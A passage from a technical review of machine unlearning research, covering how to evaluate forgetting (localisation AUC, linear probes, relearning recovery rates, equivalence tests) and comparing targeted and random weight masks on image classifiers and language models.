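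The mixed models lie on a straight line between two sets of weights, and training may never have produced any of the models in between. Wang and colleagues accept this because retuning every method to reach a chosen level of retention takes far more computation and often misses the level. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) instead runs each method with many settings, which takes more computation, and reports the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other result beats on both forgetting and retention. This avoids comparing methods at only one setting each, where the choice of setting can change the ranking.

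### What the control condition has to match

The control for a targeted mask is a random mask of the same size. Habbati and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from all masks with the same number of ones. Their runs started from the same classifier and used the same loss, learning rate, number of epochs and weight on the retain term. They also included a run without a mask, which shows whether restricting the update helps.

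Even when two masks select the same number of weights, a uniform random mask spreads them over all layers, while a targeted mask may concentrate them in a few. A difference in their results could then come entirely from the choice of layers, not the choice of weights within them. A random mask that matches the targeted mask's number of weights in each layer would separate the two explanations.

Tuning matters most when comparing losses, because their gradients can differ greatly in size. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared RMU with KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU performed clearly better and KL minimisation seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL minimisation performed much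 better than RMU. Since the result depended on which learning rate the methods shared, giving each method the same number of tuning trials is fairer than giving both identical settings.

Researchers disagree about which examples those trials may use. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) allow tuning on the forget set in *OpenUnlearning*, because a developer knows exactly which examples must be removed. Boglioni and colleagues tuned on a separate set of invented people. Tuning on the forget set is realistic for a deletion request, but it can favour methods that overfit to the wording of the examples, so the final test should at least rephrase the questions.

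### Localisation precision

When experimenters have planted knowledge at a known place, they can also check whether a method changed the right weights. Boglioni and colleagues measure this localisation precision with the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Each weight gets a score s, for example the absolute size of its change. The two groups are the weights inside and outside the oracle mask, which marks the true storage place. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from inside has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from outside, where a tie counts as half:

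AUC = P(s_in > s_out) + ½ P(s_in = s_out)

A value of 0.5 means that the method showed no preference for the mask, and 1 means that every weight inside changed more than every weight outside. Five weights are enough to work through an example:

| Weight | Inside the oracle mask? | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | 0.9 |
| w₂ | yes | 0.3 |
| w₃ | no | 0.5 |
| w₄ | no | 0.1 |
| w₅ | no | 0.0 |

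There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one inside and one outside weight. The weight w₁ changed more than each of the three outside weights, and w₂ changed more than w₄ and w₅ but less than w₃. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

If every change were a thousand times smaller, the AUC would still be 0.83, even though the model would have forgotten almost nothing. A score based only on size would also stay the same if w₁ and w₂ had moved in a direction that strengthened the knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues also try scores that take direction into account, and scores that compare each change with the one the same method makes in a model without knowledge planted in those weights. They report the highest AUC for each method.

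The AUC is thus higher for methods that stay inside the mask, as training confined to the oracle mask does by construction, but it does not measure forgetting. When Boglioni and colleagues removed planted e-mail addresses, SimNPO forgot nearly as much as training confined to the oracle mask, but its AUC was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the confined training.

### Testing what remains

Extraction strength still depends on the model's output, whereas a linear probe uses its internal activations. The experimenter freezes the model and trains a linear classifier to read the forgotten information from those activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there in an easily usable form. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes do poorly on models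 unlearned with RMU, even though jailbreak prompts can still draw out the knowledge.

Tests of internal activations also need a baseline. In a related test, Habbati and colleagues averaged the features of five images from the forgotten class and checked whether other images of that class lay closest to this average. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 25 to 27 percent of the forgotten images did so after unlearning. This does not by itself show that knowledge survived, because the figure was 25.5 percent for the retrained reference and 22.4 percent for an untrained network.

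A check that takes less work is to change the form of the question. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small language models on invented biographies and then made them unlearn the answers to questions about those people. Models that had learned to reply "I don't know" could still complete the biographies with at least 98 percent accuracy. With gradient ascent, larger models lost the answers while keeping more of the biographies than smaller models did.

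Multiple-choice scores don't depend on exact wording, but they can depend on the position of the correct answer. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that in one case, moving the correct answers to position D raised the unlearning score of gradient difference from 76 to 100. The unlearned model tended to choose A, so it had been getting questions right by accident when A was the usual answer. Shuffling the options separately for each question would prevent this.

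Relearning tests can reveal knowledge that all of these tests miss, provided that they retrain on some of the unlearned facts and test on the others, as Yang and colleagues did. The split could be half and half. Deeb and Roger divided their facts into five groups of 157 and retrained on four of them. They unlearned from plain text, then retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their measure is

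recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on the test facts after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model on the same facts after the same retraining)

Retraining on some facts should undo a general tendency to withhold, which then brings back the others if the weights still hold them. For facts that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with all three methods tested: RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. These figures are for settings that reduced retain accuracy by no more than 5 percent. Deeb and Roger chose the learning rate and number of epochs by accuracy on the test facts, which is suitable for modeling a worst-case attacker but may raise the figures slightly.

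The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 percent for the other two methods. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of the questions right, so a rate in that range may mean that almost nothing was recovered. Deeb and Roger tested only one fine-tuned dataset, but the contrast suggests that benchmarks built on fine-tuned facts make some methods look more robust than they are on pretraining knowledge.

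The design works only if the retraining facts and the test facts are independent. Suppose the retraining facts include the year of an event and the test asks for its decade. Any model could then learn the answer during retraining, so a correct answer would not show that the knowledge had survived unlearning. To check for such leaks, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached at most 31 percent on the test facts. They also had to filter WMDP, because some of its questions share information or test a general skill. In TOFU, splitting by author would be safer than splitting by question.

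A low recovery rate doesn't prove erasure, because retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a hard case by storing birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and then training only the second half to withhold some people's birthdays while giving others. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35 percent, but retraining on some of them quickly restored accuracy on the rest to 83 percent. The test therefore detected the hidden knowledge, though the hiding was artificial.

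### When "no significant difference" means no difference

Whether localisation matters often depends on whether a random mask works as well as a targeted one. An ordinary significance test cannot establish that they work equally well. Its p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. A p-value above 0.05 may mean that the methods are equal, or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect a difference.

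Two one-sided tests (TOST) address the claim directly. The experimenter first fixes a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter. One test then asks whether the data rule out a true difference of −δ or lower, and the other whether they rule out +δ or higher. For an observed average difference d with standard error SE, the two statistics are

t₁ = (d + δ)/SE and t₂ = (δ − d)/SE

If both t₁ and t₂ exceed the critical value, the data support a difference smaller than the margin δ. Suppose two masks differ by 1 percentage point on average over ten image classes, and δ is 5 points. The critical value is then 1.83 at the 5 percent level. With a standard error of 3 points, t₁ is 2.00 but t₂ is only 1.33, so the experiment has not shown equivalence. With a standard error of 1 point, t₁ is 6 and t₂ is 4, so the experiment has shown equivalence. An ordinary test finds no significant difference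 in either case.

Habbati and colleagues tested for equivalence using TOST with a margin of 5 points, slightly more than the variation they saw between runs with different random seeds. On CIFAR-100, the SalUn mask and the random mask differed by 1.2 points in the five-image test. This difference was not significant, but the equivalence test was not significant either (p = 0.08). They estimate that this comparison would need about 40 classes instead of ten. Linear probes gave less variable results, and the masks were equivalent on that measure. However, a real advantage of 2 or 3 points would also count as equivalent under the 5-point margin.

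In experiments with planted knowledge, Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between oracle and random masks (all p-values were above 0.3). They tested for a difference and set no equivalence margin, so the p-values alone don't show that the masks are equivalent.

### How far metrics and tuning change the rankings

Dorna and colleagues tested the measures before using them to rank methods. They trained 30 models with TOFU's forget facts and 30 without them, and checked how well each of 12 measures told the two groups apart. They then checked whether each measure's results for unlearned models still held after relearning and after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. Extraction strength scored highest overall, with 0.85 out of 1, but its score for relearning was only 0.68. Three of the four membership-inference measures separated the two groups at least as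 well as extraction strength did, but were much less robust to quantisation. These results all come from TOFU and a 1-billion-parameter model.

Dorna and colleagues then ranked eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of their forgetting, privacy and utility scores, which is low whenever any one of the three is low. The privacy score measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained reference in membership-inference tests. The table shows four of the methods and the reference. The reference's value in the last column is calculated from its published scores using the same formula.

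| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three parts | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (5th) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (joint 4th) | 0.69 (4th) |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.87 (1st) |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

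Leaving privacy out of the ranking moves gradient difference from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. It would also put the retrained reference behind six of the eight methods. The forgetting score keeps rising as a model moves past the reference, so a ranking without privacy rewards excessive forgetting.

Tuning may partly explain gradient difference's poor result in the full ranking. Dorna and colleagues ran 27 trials of each method and chose the best one by forgetting and utility alone, because developers normally have no retrained reference model, which the privacy score requires. This rule tends to select aggressive settings, which then lower the final score.

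Wang and colleagues compared the methods differently and got a different ranking. They tuned each method, mixed the unlearned model's weights with the original's until retention was close to its original level, and compared only how much of the forget set remained. For removing a tenth of TOFU's authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, gradient difference left an extraction strength of 0.10 and NPO left 0.37. For removing 5 percent, the order reversed, with 0.34 for gradient difference and 0.11 for NPO.

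The benchmarks have weaknesses that no choice of formula can fix. TOFU's original tests reuse the training questions, and its answers are long enough that a model can score well on word overlap by repeating the template around a fact. MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books, includes a privacy measure whose result can reverse after the model is quantised. WMDP contains overlapping questions, which Deeb and Roger had to filter out. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge criticism of popular benchmarks as "weak measures of unlearning progress".

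TOFU and MUSE fine-tune a model on the material it will later unlearn. Chew and colleagues used NPO with the same settings to remove fine-tuned knowledge and pretraining knowledge. The fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the data, while the pretraining knowledge faded much more slowly. They then tuned nine methods separately on real-world pretraining knowledge and tested them on images that had not been used for unlearning. Gradient difference came first on LLaVA and second on a Qwen model, and NPO came last on both. KL minimisation fell from third on LLaVA to seventh on Qwen. Krishnan and colleagues found that facts that appeared more often in training were harder to unlearn, so two studies with different forget sets may get different results even if they use the same method and metric.

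*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, measured how well method rankings carry over between models. A different method won on each of three base models, but the overall rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.94. Methods that ruined one model usually ruined the others, while the order of the successful methods changed. Testing on a single model can therefore identify methods that fail badly, but a narrow lead on one model, such as one mask's lead over another, is weak evidence until it also appears on other models.

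## Swapping the mask on ordinarily trained models

In an ordinarily trained model, nobody knows which weights store a given fact, so researchers cannot check whether a mask selects the right ones. They can still swap masks while keeping the objective fixed, then compare the resulting models. In these experiments, the choice of layers has mattered more consistently than tailoring the choice of weights to a particular fact or class.

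### Does causal tracing show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model knew, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. For each fact they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers, which gave every layer a score for how much of the right answer it could restore. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP weight matrix, to make the model give a false answer such as "Sweden". They repeated the edit at nine different layers and measured its success as

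rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edit made the new answer certain.

If the best place to edit a fact is the place where the model stores it, the rewrite score should rise with the tracing score. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how well the edited layer and the tracing score predict the rewrite score:

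| Predictor | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing score | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, the tracing score for the individual fact explains only another 0.1 percent of the variance.

These figures make tracing look worse than the experiment justifies. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that layer, and the others left little variation for any score to predict. Hase and colleagues partly answer this objection with further experiments. In one, they erased facts by lowering the probability of the true answer, which is close to unlearning by gradient ascent. They did this with two editing methods and with ordinary gradient training of one layer or five. Across this task and three related ones, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance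 on average. Tracing scores could have explained much of the rest, but they added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit to one layer can override the others. This would explain why editing works at so many layers, but an overridden fact may still be in the model. They measured the model's answers and did not try to recover the original facts. Their results therefore show that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit a model to change its answer, but not whether it could guide erasure. They also compared whole layers, so they could not show whether some weights within a layer are better targets than others.

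### Four masks on an image classifier

Habbati and colleagues compared masks at the level of single weights. They trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network for classifying images, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then removed one class at a time, testing ten classes from each dataset with three random seeds per class. Every run used the random-label objective with a retain term and the same training settings. The SalUn mask, the Fisher mask and a random mask each let half of the weights change, and a fourth condition had no mask.

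Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero in all four conditions. Habbati and colleagues then examined the features that the network passes to its final layer. The table shows the percentage of forgotten images that their five-image test (prototype recovery) still matched to the right class.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| SalUn mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
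| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| Fisher mask | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained reference | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the conditions passed an equivalence test (TOST) with a margin of 5 points. Linear probe results also differed little between conditions, by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. Habbati and colleagues then varied the mask size from 10 to 70 percent of the weights for three classes of each dataset, and the SalUn mask had no consistent advantage at any size.

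On CIFAR-10, however, all four conditions failed in the same way. They scored within about a point of the original model, so unlearning had hardly changed how the class was arranged in the features, whichever weights it updated. No mask could make this objective work, though masks might still help with an objective that does change the features.

CIFAR-100 is more informative because every condition lowered the score from 67.9 to about the level of the retrained reference, and the masks ended within two points of each other. The scores vary too much between classes to establish equivalence. The linear probe results vary less, but they span a narrow range. On CIFAR-10, the probe identified 98.0 percent of the forgotten images after unlearning with the SalUn mask and 91.8 percent in the retrained reference. The equivalence test's 5-point margin is almost as large as that 6.2-point gap, so the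 tiny differences observed between masks are better evidence than the test.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier assigned most images of each forgotten class to the next class in alphabetical order, so airplanes became automobiles, and trucks, the last class, became airplanes. This happened with the SalUn mask, with the random mask and without a mask. Habbati and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the learned features. More likely, the training code gave every image of a class the same wrong label, since labels drawn at random would have spread the images over nine classes. If so, the network only had to relabel each cluster of images as a whole, without breaking it up. That would help explain the high recovery scores on CIFAR-10, and the result might differ with truly random labels.

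### Late layers and overlapping masks

Habbati and colleagues offer two reasons why the mask made no difference. One is that the gradient already concentrates in the late layers, so every mask ends up changing the same part of the network. ResNet-18 has four main groups of layers followed by a classification layer. Groups 3 and 4 and the classification layer together received about 92 percent of the forget gradient, measured by its squared size, on CIFAR-10 and 81 percent on CIFAR-100.

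But the late layers also contain about 94 percent of the weights, as the study's figures on the composition of the SalUn mask imply. A gradient spread evenly over the network would therefore have about 94 percent of its squared size there, and a random mask selects about 94 percent of its weights there. The forget gradient is thus no more concentrated in the late layers than chance on CIFAR-10, and less than chance on CIFAR-100. The gradient of the random-label loss, which drives the update, is more concentrated there than chance on CIFAR-10, with 99 percent of its squared size in the late layers, but not on CIFAR-100, with 89 percent.

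The other proposed reason is that SalUn masks barely depend on which class is being removed. Masks for two different CIFAR-10 classes had an average overlap (weights in both masks divided by weights in at least one) of 0.397, and a class's mask had an overlap of 0.395 with a mask computed from the retain set. Random masks have an overlap of 0.333. Habbati and colleagues conclude that SalUn selects largely the same weights whichever class it is meant to remove.

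SalUn's masks do depend on the images to be forgotten. If SalUn selected the same weights for every class, the overlap between masks would be close to 1. An overlap of 0.397 means that two masks share about 57 percent of their weights, compared with 50 percent by chance. Masks computed from the same images with scrambled labels overlapped much more, at 0.674. Yet SalUn's masks worked no better than random ones, which is stronger evidence against its selection rule than if the masks had ignored the class.

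### Freezing the late layers

To test their explanation that forgetting depends on the late layers, Habbati and colleagues froze group 4 and the classification layer and trained only the earlier weights, about a quarter of the total. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4 percent in all 60 runs, and accuracy on the other classes stayed at the level of the retrained reference. Training took somewhat longer, with a median of two to three epochs on CIFAR-100 instead of one. They accept that this refutes part of their explanation, because the network can stop recognising a class without any change to the last group of layers.

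The same experiment produced the study's largest effect of location. On CIFAR-100, the five-image test recovered 59.0 percent of the forgotten images when only early weights had changed, and 25.5 percent with the SalUn mask. Changing the late layers moved the features to the level of the retrained reference, while changing the early layers left them much closer to the original.

The linear probe showed almost no difference, at 92.2 percent for the early weights and 92.5 percent for SalUn. Habbati and colleagues conclude from this that the model retains information about the class wherever it is updated, and that better erasure therefore needs a different objective. But the probe also identified 87.4 percent of the images in the retrained reference, which had never trained on the class, so most of its success requires no stored knowledge. The two measures differ on how much location matters,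 and the probe is too insensitive to settle the question.

The study covers only the removal of whole classes, using one small architecture and one objective. It does not cover language models, image generators or the removal of scattered training images. Fan and colleagues reported SalUn's benefits for the last two.

### Masks from research on memorisation

*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation, partly with the same network and dataset. It counts an example as memorised if a classifier can label it correctly only because it was in the training data. The main experiment removed half of the images of two CIFAR-10 classes, a tenth of the training set. The retrained reference model still learns both classes from the remaining images.

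They compared several rules for choosing weights:

- Two simple rules select the layers closest to the input (shallowest) or closest to the output (deepest).
- SalUn's rule selects single weights by the size of their forget gradient.
- CritMem, a rule that Maini and colleagues published in 2023, works through the forget set one image at a time. It resets the most critical channel, then the next, until the model misclassifies the image. A channel is a group of weights that together compute one feature.
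- Their own rule scores each weight by |θᵢ g_f,i|, its value times its forget gradient, and averages the highest scores in each channel. It then selects whole channels until it reaches a fixed share of the weights.

They combined these rules with three unlearning algorithms. Two of them, random labels and gradient difference, are familiar. The third, reset and fine-tune, has no forgetting loss. It replaces the selected weights with new random values, then trains those weights and the final layer on the retain set.

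The table gives their results for the two-class forget set as percentage-point differences from the retrained reference. A positive figure for forget accuracy means the model forgot too little.

| Weights that may change | Algorithm | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Gradient difference | +4.4 | −4.6 |
| All | Random labels | +1.6 | −4.3 |
| SalUn's rule, 30% | Random labels | +2.8 | −4.6 |
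| CritMem, 16% | Random labels | +1.8 | −4.9 |
| Shallowest layers, 25% | Random labels | −1.3 | −5.9 |
| SalUn's rule, 16% | Reset and fine-tune | +8.3 | −3.5 |
| CritMem, 16% | Reset and fine-tune | +13.3 | −2.9 |
| Their own rule, 16% | Reset and fine-tune | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| Their own rule, 30% | Reset and fine-tune | −0.4 | −2.2 |

With random labels, using SalUn's mask brought the model no closer to the reference than using no mask. The same was true when the forget set was a random tenth of all images, where the gap in forget accuracy was 3.8 points with the mask and 1.7 without it. This matches what Habbati and colleagues found. With reset and fine-tune, the choice of masking rule made a large difference. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues report that their rule also did best with the other two algorithms, but they present that comparison in a chart without exact values.

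Their most important control used random masks with the same number of weights in each layer as the rule's mask. If a rule selected whole channels, so did its random mask. All masks covered 16 percent of the weights, and the unlearning algorithm was reset-and-fine-tune. The figures are again forget accuracy in points above the reference.

| Rule | Weights chosen by the rule | Random weights in the same layers |
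|---|---|---|
| CritMem | 13.3 | 18.6 |
| SalUn's rule | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Their own rule | 2.9 | 8.6 |

Within the same layers, changing the weights each rule selected brought the model 5 to 6 points closer to the reference than changing randomly selected weights. This is the clearest evidence from ordinarily trained models that it can matter which weights are changed.

The random masks also show that how the weights are divided among the layers matters by itself. CritMem and the new rule both select whole channels, so their random versions differ only in this division. It made a difference of 10 points, more than targeting within layers did. Random channels divided among the layers as under the new rule did about as well as the weights SalUn's rule picked individually.

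Targeting may also improve forgetting partly because resetting important weights does more damage than resetting unimportant ones. The targeted masks lowered test accuracy more than the random masks did. With the new rule, test accuracy fell by 2.6 points with the targeted mask and 1.9 with the random one. A comparison at equal test accuracy would show how much of the gain in forgetting comes from precision rather than from the extra damage. Precision probably accounts for some of the gain, because the difference in test accuracy is small by comparison.

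The results depend heavily on how the rule selects weights. At a budget of about 15 percent, SalUn's plain gradient scores left forget accuracy 7.6 points above the reference. Multiplying the gradients by the weights, while still choosing weights individually, pushed forget accuracy 15.1 points below the reference and test accuracy 11.6 points below. Choosing whole channels by plain gradients left forget accuracy 12.3 points above the reference. Only combining the two changes worked, leaving forget accuracy 1.6 points below the reference.

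The new rule also gained little from using the forget set specifically. When Torkzadehmahani and colleagues computed its scores from the entire training set instead, the gap in forget accuracy grew from 1.6 to 2.5 points for the two-class forget set and from 0.7 to 1.7 points for the random one. Test accuracy was slightly better in both cases. Most of the rule's success therefore comes from finding channels that are important for the model in general.

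The new rule also did better on other networks, though less clearly. On a vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers, reset and fine-tune brought forget accuracy to within 0.8 points of the reference with the new rule, 1.7 with SalUn's rule and 5.2 with the shallowest layers. On a larger convolutional network trained on 100 classes of photographs, the new rule's lead over SalUn's was smaller than the uncertainty in the results.

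In a follow-up, *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) add the retain set to the scores, because a channel can matter equally to the forgotten images and to retained images that resemble them. Before selecting channels, they subtract each weight's retain score from its forget score, or divide the forget score by the retain score. Average accuracy can hide damage to a few images, so they also test the model on the 4,575 retained images closest to the forgotten ones in the original model's features. In eleven settings with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the new scores reduced the damage to these images. This suggests that a mask can protect related knowledge better when the rule for choosing it accounts for what the model must keep.

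### Why the classifier studies disagree

Habbati and colleagues removed whole classes, while Torkzadehmahani and colleagues removed only some of the images. This difference in task can't be the whole explanation, because SalUn's mask didn't help with random labels on either task.

A weak control doesn't explain the disagreement either, because the study that found that targeting helps used the stricter control. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues matched their random masks layer by layer, while Habbati and colleagues drew theirs from the whole network.

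The choice of measures explains more of the difference between the two studies' results. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues judged models by accuracy and by a membership-inference test. In their main results, that test uses only the predicted label, so it largely repeats the accuracy figures. They did not examine the models' features, so their reset models might also have kept much of what Habbati and colleagues were looking for.

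The choice of membership test may also affect how useful SalUn's mask appears. In Fan and colleagues' experiment with random images, unmasked random labelling differed from the reference by about 2.4 points on forget accuracy but 24.5 on the membership test. The membership test accounts for most of the average gap that the mask closed, and a test that uses only predicted labels could miss such a benefit. Bai and colleagues reproduced SalUn's close match to the reference, with an average gap of 1.2 points over five seeds, but they did not run random labelling without the mask, so their result doesn't show how much the mask contributed.

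The algorithm is the most plausible explanation. Training a model towards a wrong label can succeed by changing whatever weights are free to move, as the experiment with frozen late layers showed. Reset and fine-tune has no such training target and removes information only by erasing the selected weights, so the result depends on what those weights were doing. If so, the choice of mask would matter most for algorithms that delete and least for algorithms that train the model to give a different output. To test this, researchers could apply reset and fine-tune with targeted and random masks and then examine the features, which neither study did.

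### Evidence from transformers

No one appears to have repeated the four-mask experiment exactly on a transformer. This would be especially useful because the blocks of a standard transformer are all the same size, which would separate the effect of depth from the effect of size. In ResNet-18 the two are hard to separate because the late layers hold most of the weights.

Existing work on language models shows why such an experiment needs random masks of equal size. Jia and colleagues applied NPO to TOFU and used a pruning method to choose which weights could change. As they allowed fewer weights to change, forgetting dropped sharply, and forgetting clearly traded off against utility. Lee and colleagues did compare published rules with random masks in a language model, in their work on planted knowledge.

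The closest 2026 study keeps the objective fixed and compares many rules. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, argue that a rule should predict what the planned update will do instead of looking for where the knowledge is. For each value vector in the MLP layers, they take the change that the first unlearning step would make to that vector alone. They estimate the effect of this change from the gradients and compute

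score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted gain in forgetting. R is the predicted damage to the retain set, and P is the predicted damage to other behaviour that should stay the same. N is the predicted change on neutral material, which lowers the score of vectors with broad effects, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method then lets the highest-scoring vectors change.

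Qian and colleagues compared their method with ten other selection methods on data derived from TOFU, using both NPO and SimNPO. Every method could change the same number of weights. Their method had the better average in 19 of the 20 comparisons, but several of the margins were close to zero. It also had an advantage over a fixed mask, because late in training it can try replacing up to a tenth of the selected vectors, run five versions to the end and keep the one that scores best. The margins therefore don't measure the quality of the initial mask alone.

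Their comparison of the two objectives bears more directly on whether where to change a model and how to change it are separate choices. For the same model and data, the vectors selected for NPO and SimNPO had an overlap of 0.143, so the two sets shared only about a quarter of their members. If the best weights to change were just those that store the knowledge, switching between two such similar losses should have changed the selection much less. The low overlap suggests that a mask chosen for one objective may be a poor choice for another, but it doesn't prove that each loss needs different weights, because the scores are only predictions from the start of training.

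## Planting knowledge at a known place and trying to remove it

If a targeted mask does no better than a random one, the localisation rule may have picked the wrong weights, or there may have been no right ones to pick. Boglioni and colleagues argue that agreement with a second rule cannot settle this, because nobody knows whether either rule is correct. Planting knowledge gives experimenters a known answer to check a rule against. They choose some weights, freeze the rest and train the model on new facts, so whatever the model learns has to come from changes to the chosen weights, which form the oracle mask.

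### How well rules find planted sentences

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) ran a precursor to the later experiments in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*. They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four language models trained on older text, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each sentence, they started with a fresh copy of the model, chose 1 percent or 0.1 percent of its value vectors at random, and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then used each localisation rule to select some vectors in every layer, and scored the rule by the share of the trained vectors it found.

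When the sentence was planted in 1 percent of the largest model's vectors and each method nominated the same number, activation scores found 8 percent of the planted vectors. Two methods adapted from network pruning found 37 and 40 percent, and random nomination found 1 percent. The pruning methods evaluate neurons jointly, by learning which ones can be removed while the model still reproduces the sentence. With 0.1 percent planted, the non-random methods found between 29 and 49 percent. Chang and colleagues suspect that a model does not use every vector it is allowed to change, and that it leaves a smaller share unused when it is allowed to change fewer. An oracle mask therefore contains the weights that store the planted knowledge, but it may also contain weights that store none of it.

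They also tested texts that the models had memorised in ordinary pretraining, by switching off the neurons that the rules selected. In the largest model, switching off 0.5 percent of the neurons with the more effective pruning method cut accuracy on the target text by 58 points, but it also cut accuracy on other memorised texts by 15 points. Making GPT-2 XL forget one postal address often made it forget others, and quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible showed a similar pattern. Either the rules are imprecise or related texts share neurons.

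Chang and colleagues switched neurons off instead of retraining them because they thought gradient training was flexible enough to succeed even at a badly chosen place. If that is right, a better localisation rule may not improve unlearning. They did not test this, but Lee and colleagues later did.

### Published rules lose to random value vectors

Lee and colleagues first ran an ordinary mask swap, without planting any knowledge. They fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on TOFU and used NPO to make them forget a tenth of the authors. They allowed only a tenth of the value vectors to change, chosen either by one of three published rules or at random. The table gives the results as AUES, the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, and MU95, the logarithm of forget quality at a 5 percent loss of utility. Higher is better for both.

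| Choice of value vectors | Llama: AUES | Llama: MU95 | OLMo: AUES | OLMo: MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (mean of three) | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation scores | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors did best in every column. On Llama, WAGLE trails in AUES by less than the random masks vary among themselves, but on OLMo every rule trails by at least 0.04.

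Lee and colleagues had adapted WAGLE and MemFlex to value vectors, which might have disadvantaged those rules. They therefore repeated the comparison on Llama with WAGLE's original procedure, which allows 80 percent of the individual weights to change. WAGLE scored 0.532 and the random mask 0.536. In two further checks, one with 5 percent of the vectors and one with RMU as the objective, WAGLE led by 0.005 in AUES. Its MU95 was worse than the random mask's in all three comparisons.

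The learning rates suggest why the rules failed. Lee and colleagues set them so that the model forgot nearly all of the forget set by the end under each method. In the main comparison, activation scores and WAGLE needed only a sixth of the learning rate used for random vectors. The rules had evidently picked vectors that strongly influenced the answers about the forgotten authors. But changing those vectors damaged the retained answers at least as much as changing random ones did, so their influence was not specific to the forget set. At equal learning rates, the rules would have looked successful because changing the vectors they picked makes the model forget faster.

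### Unlearning in the right tenth and in the wrong tenth

These results leave open whether the rules failed to find the right vectors or whether finding them would not have helped. To separate the two explanations, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves:

1. They fine-tuned all the parameters of a pretrained model on the retain set. The result is the retrained reference, since it has never seen the forget set.
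2. They drew a tenth of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set, with an extra term to protect the retain set. These vectors are the oracle mask.
3. They drew a different tenth at random from the remaining vectors, then unlearned once with only the oracle vectors free to change and once with only the other tenth.

The oracle mask seems to have a large advantage, because restoring its vectors to their values after step 1 would exactly recover the reference model. Unlearning with the random mask leaves the planted changes in place and can only compensate for them.

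The table shows the average AUES over five random seeds for four objectives. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's term by a power of its probability. The refusal objective is direct preference optimisation with "I don't know" as the preferred answer.

| Objective | Llama: random | Llama: oracle | OLMo: random | OLMo: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
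| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Refusals | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
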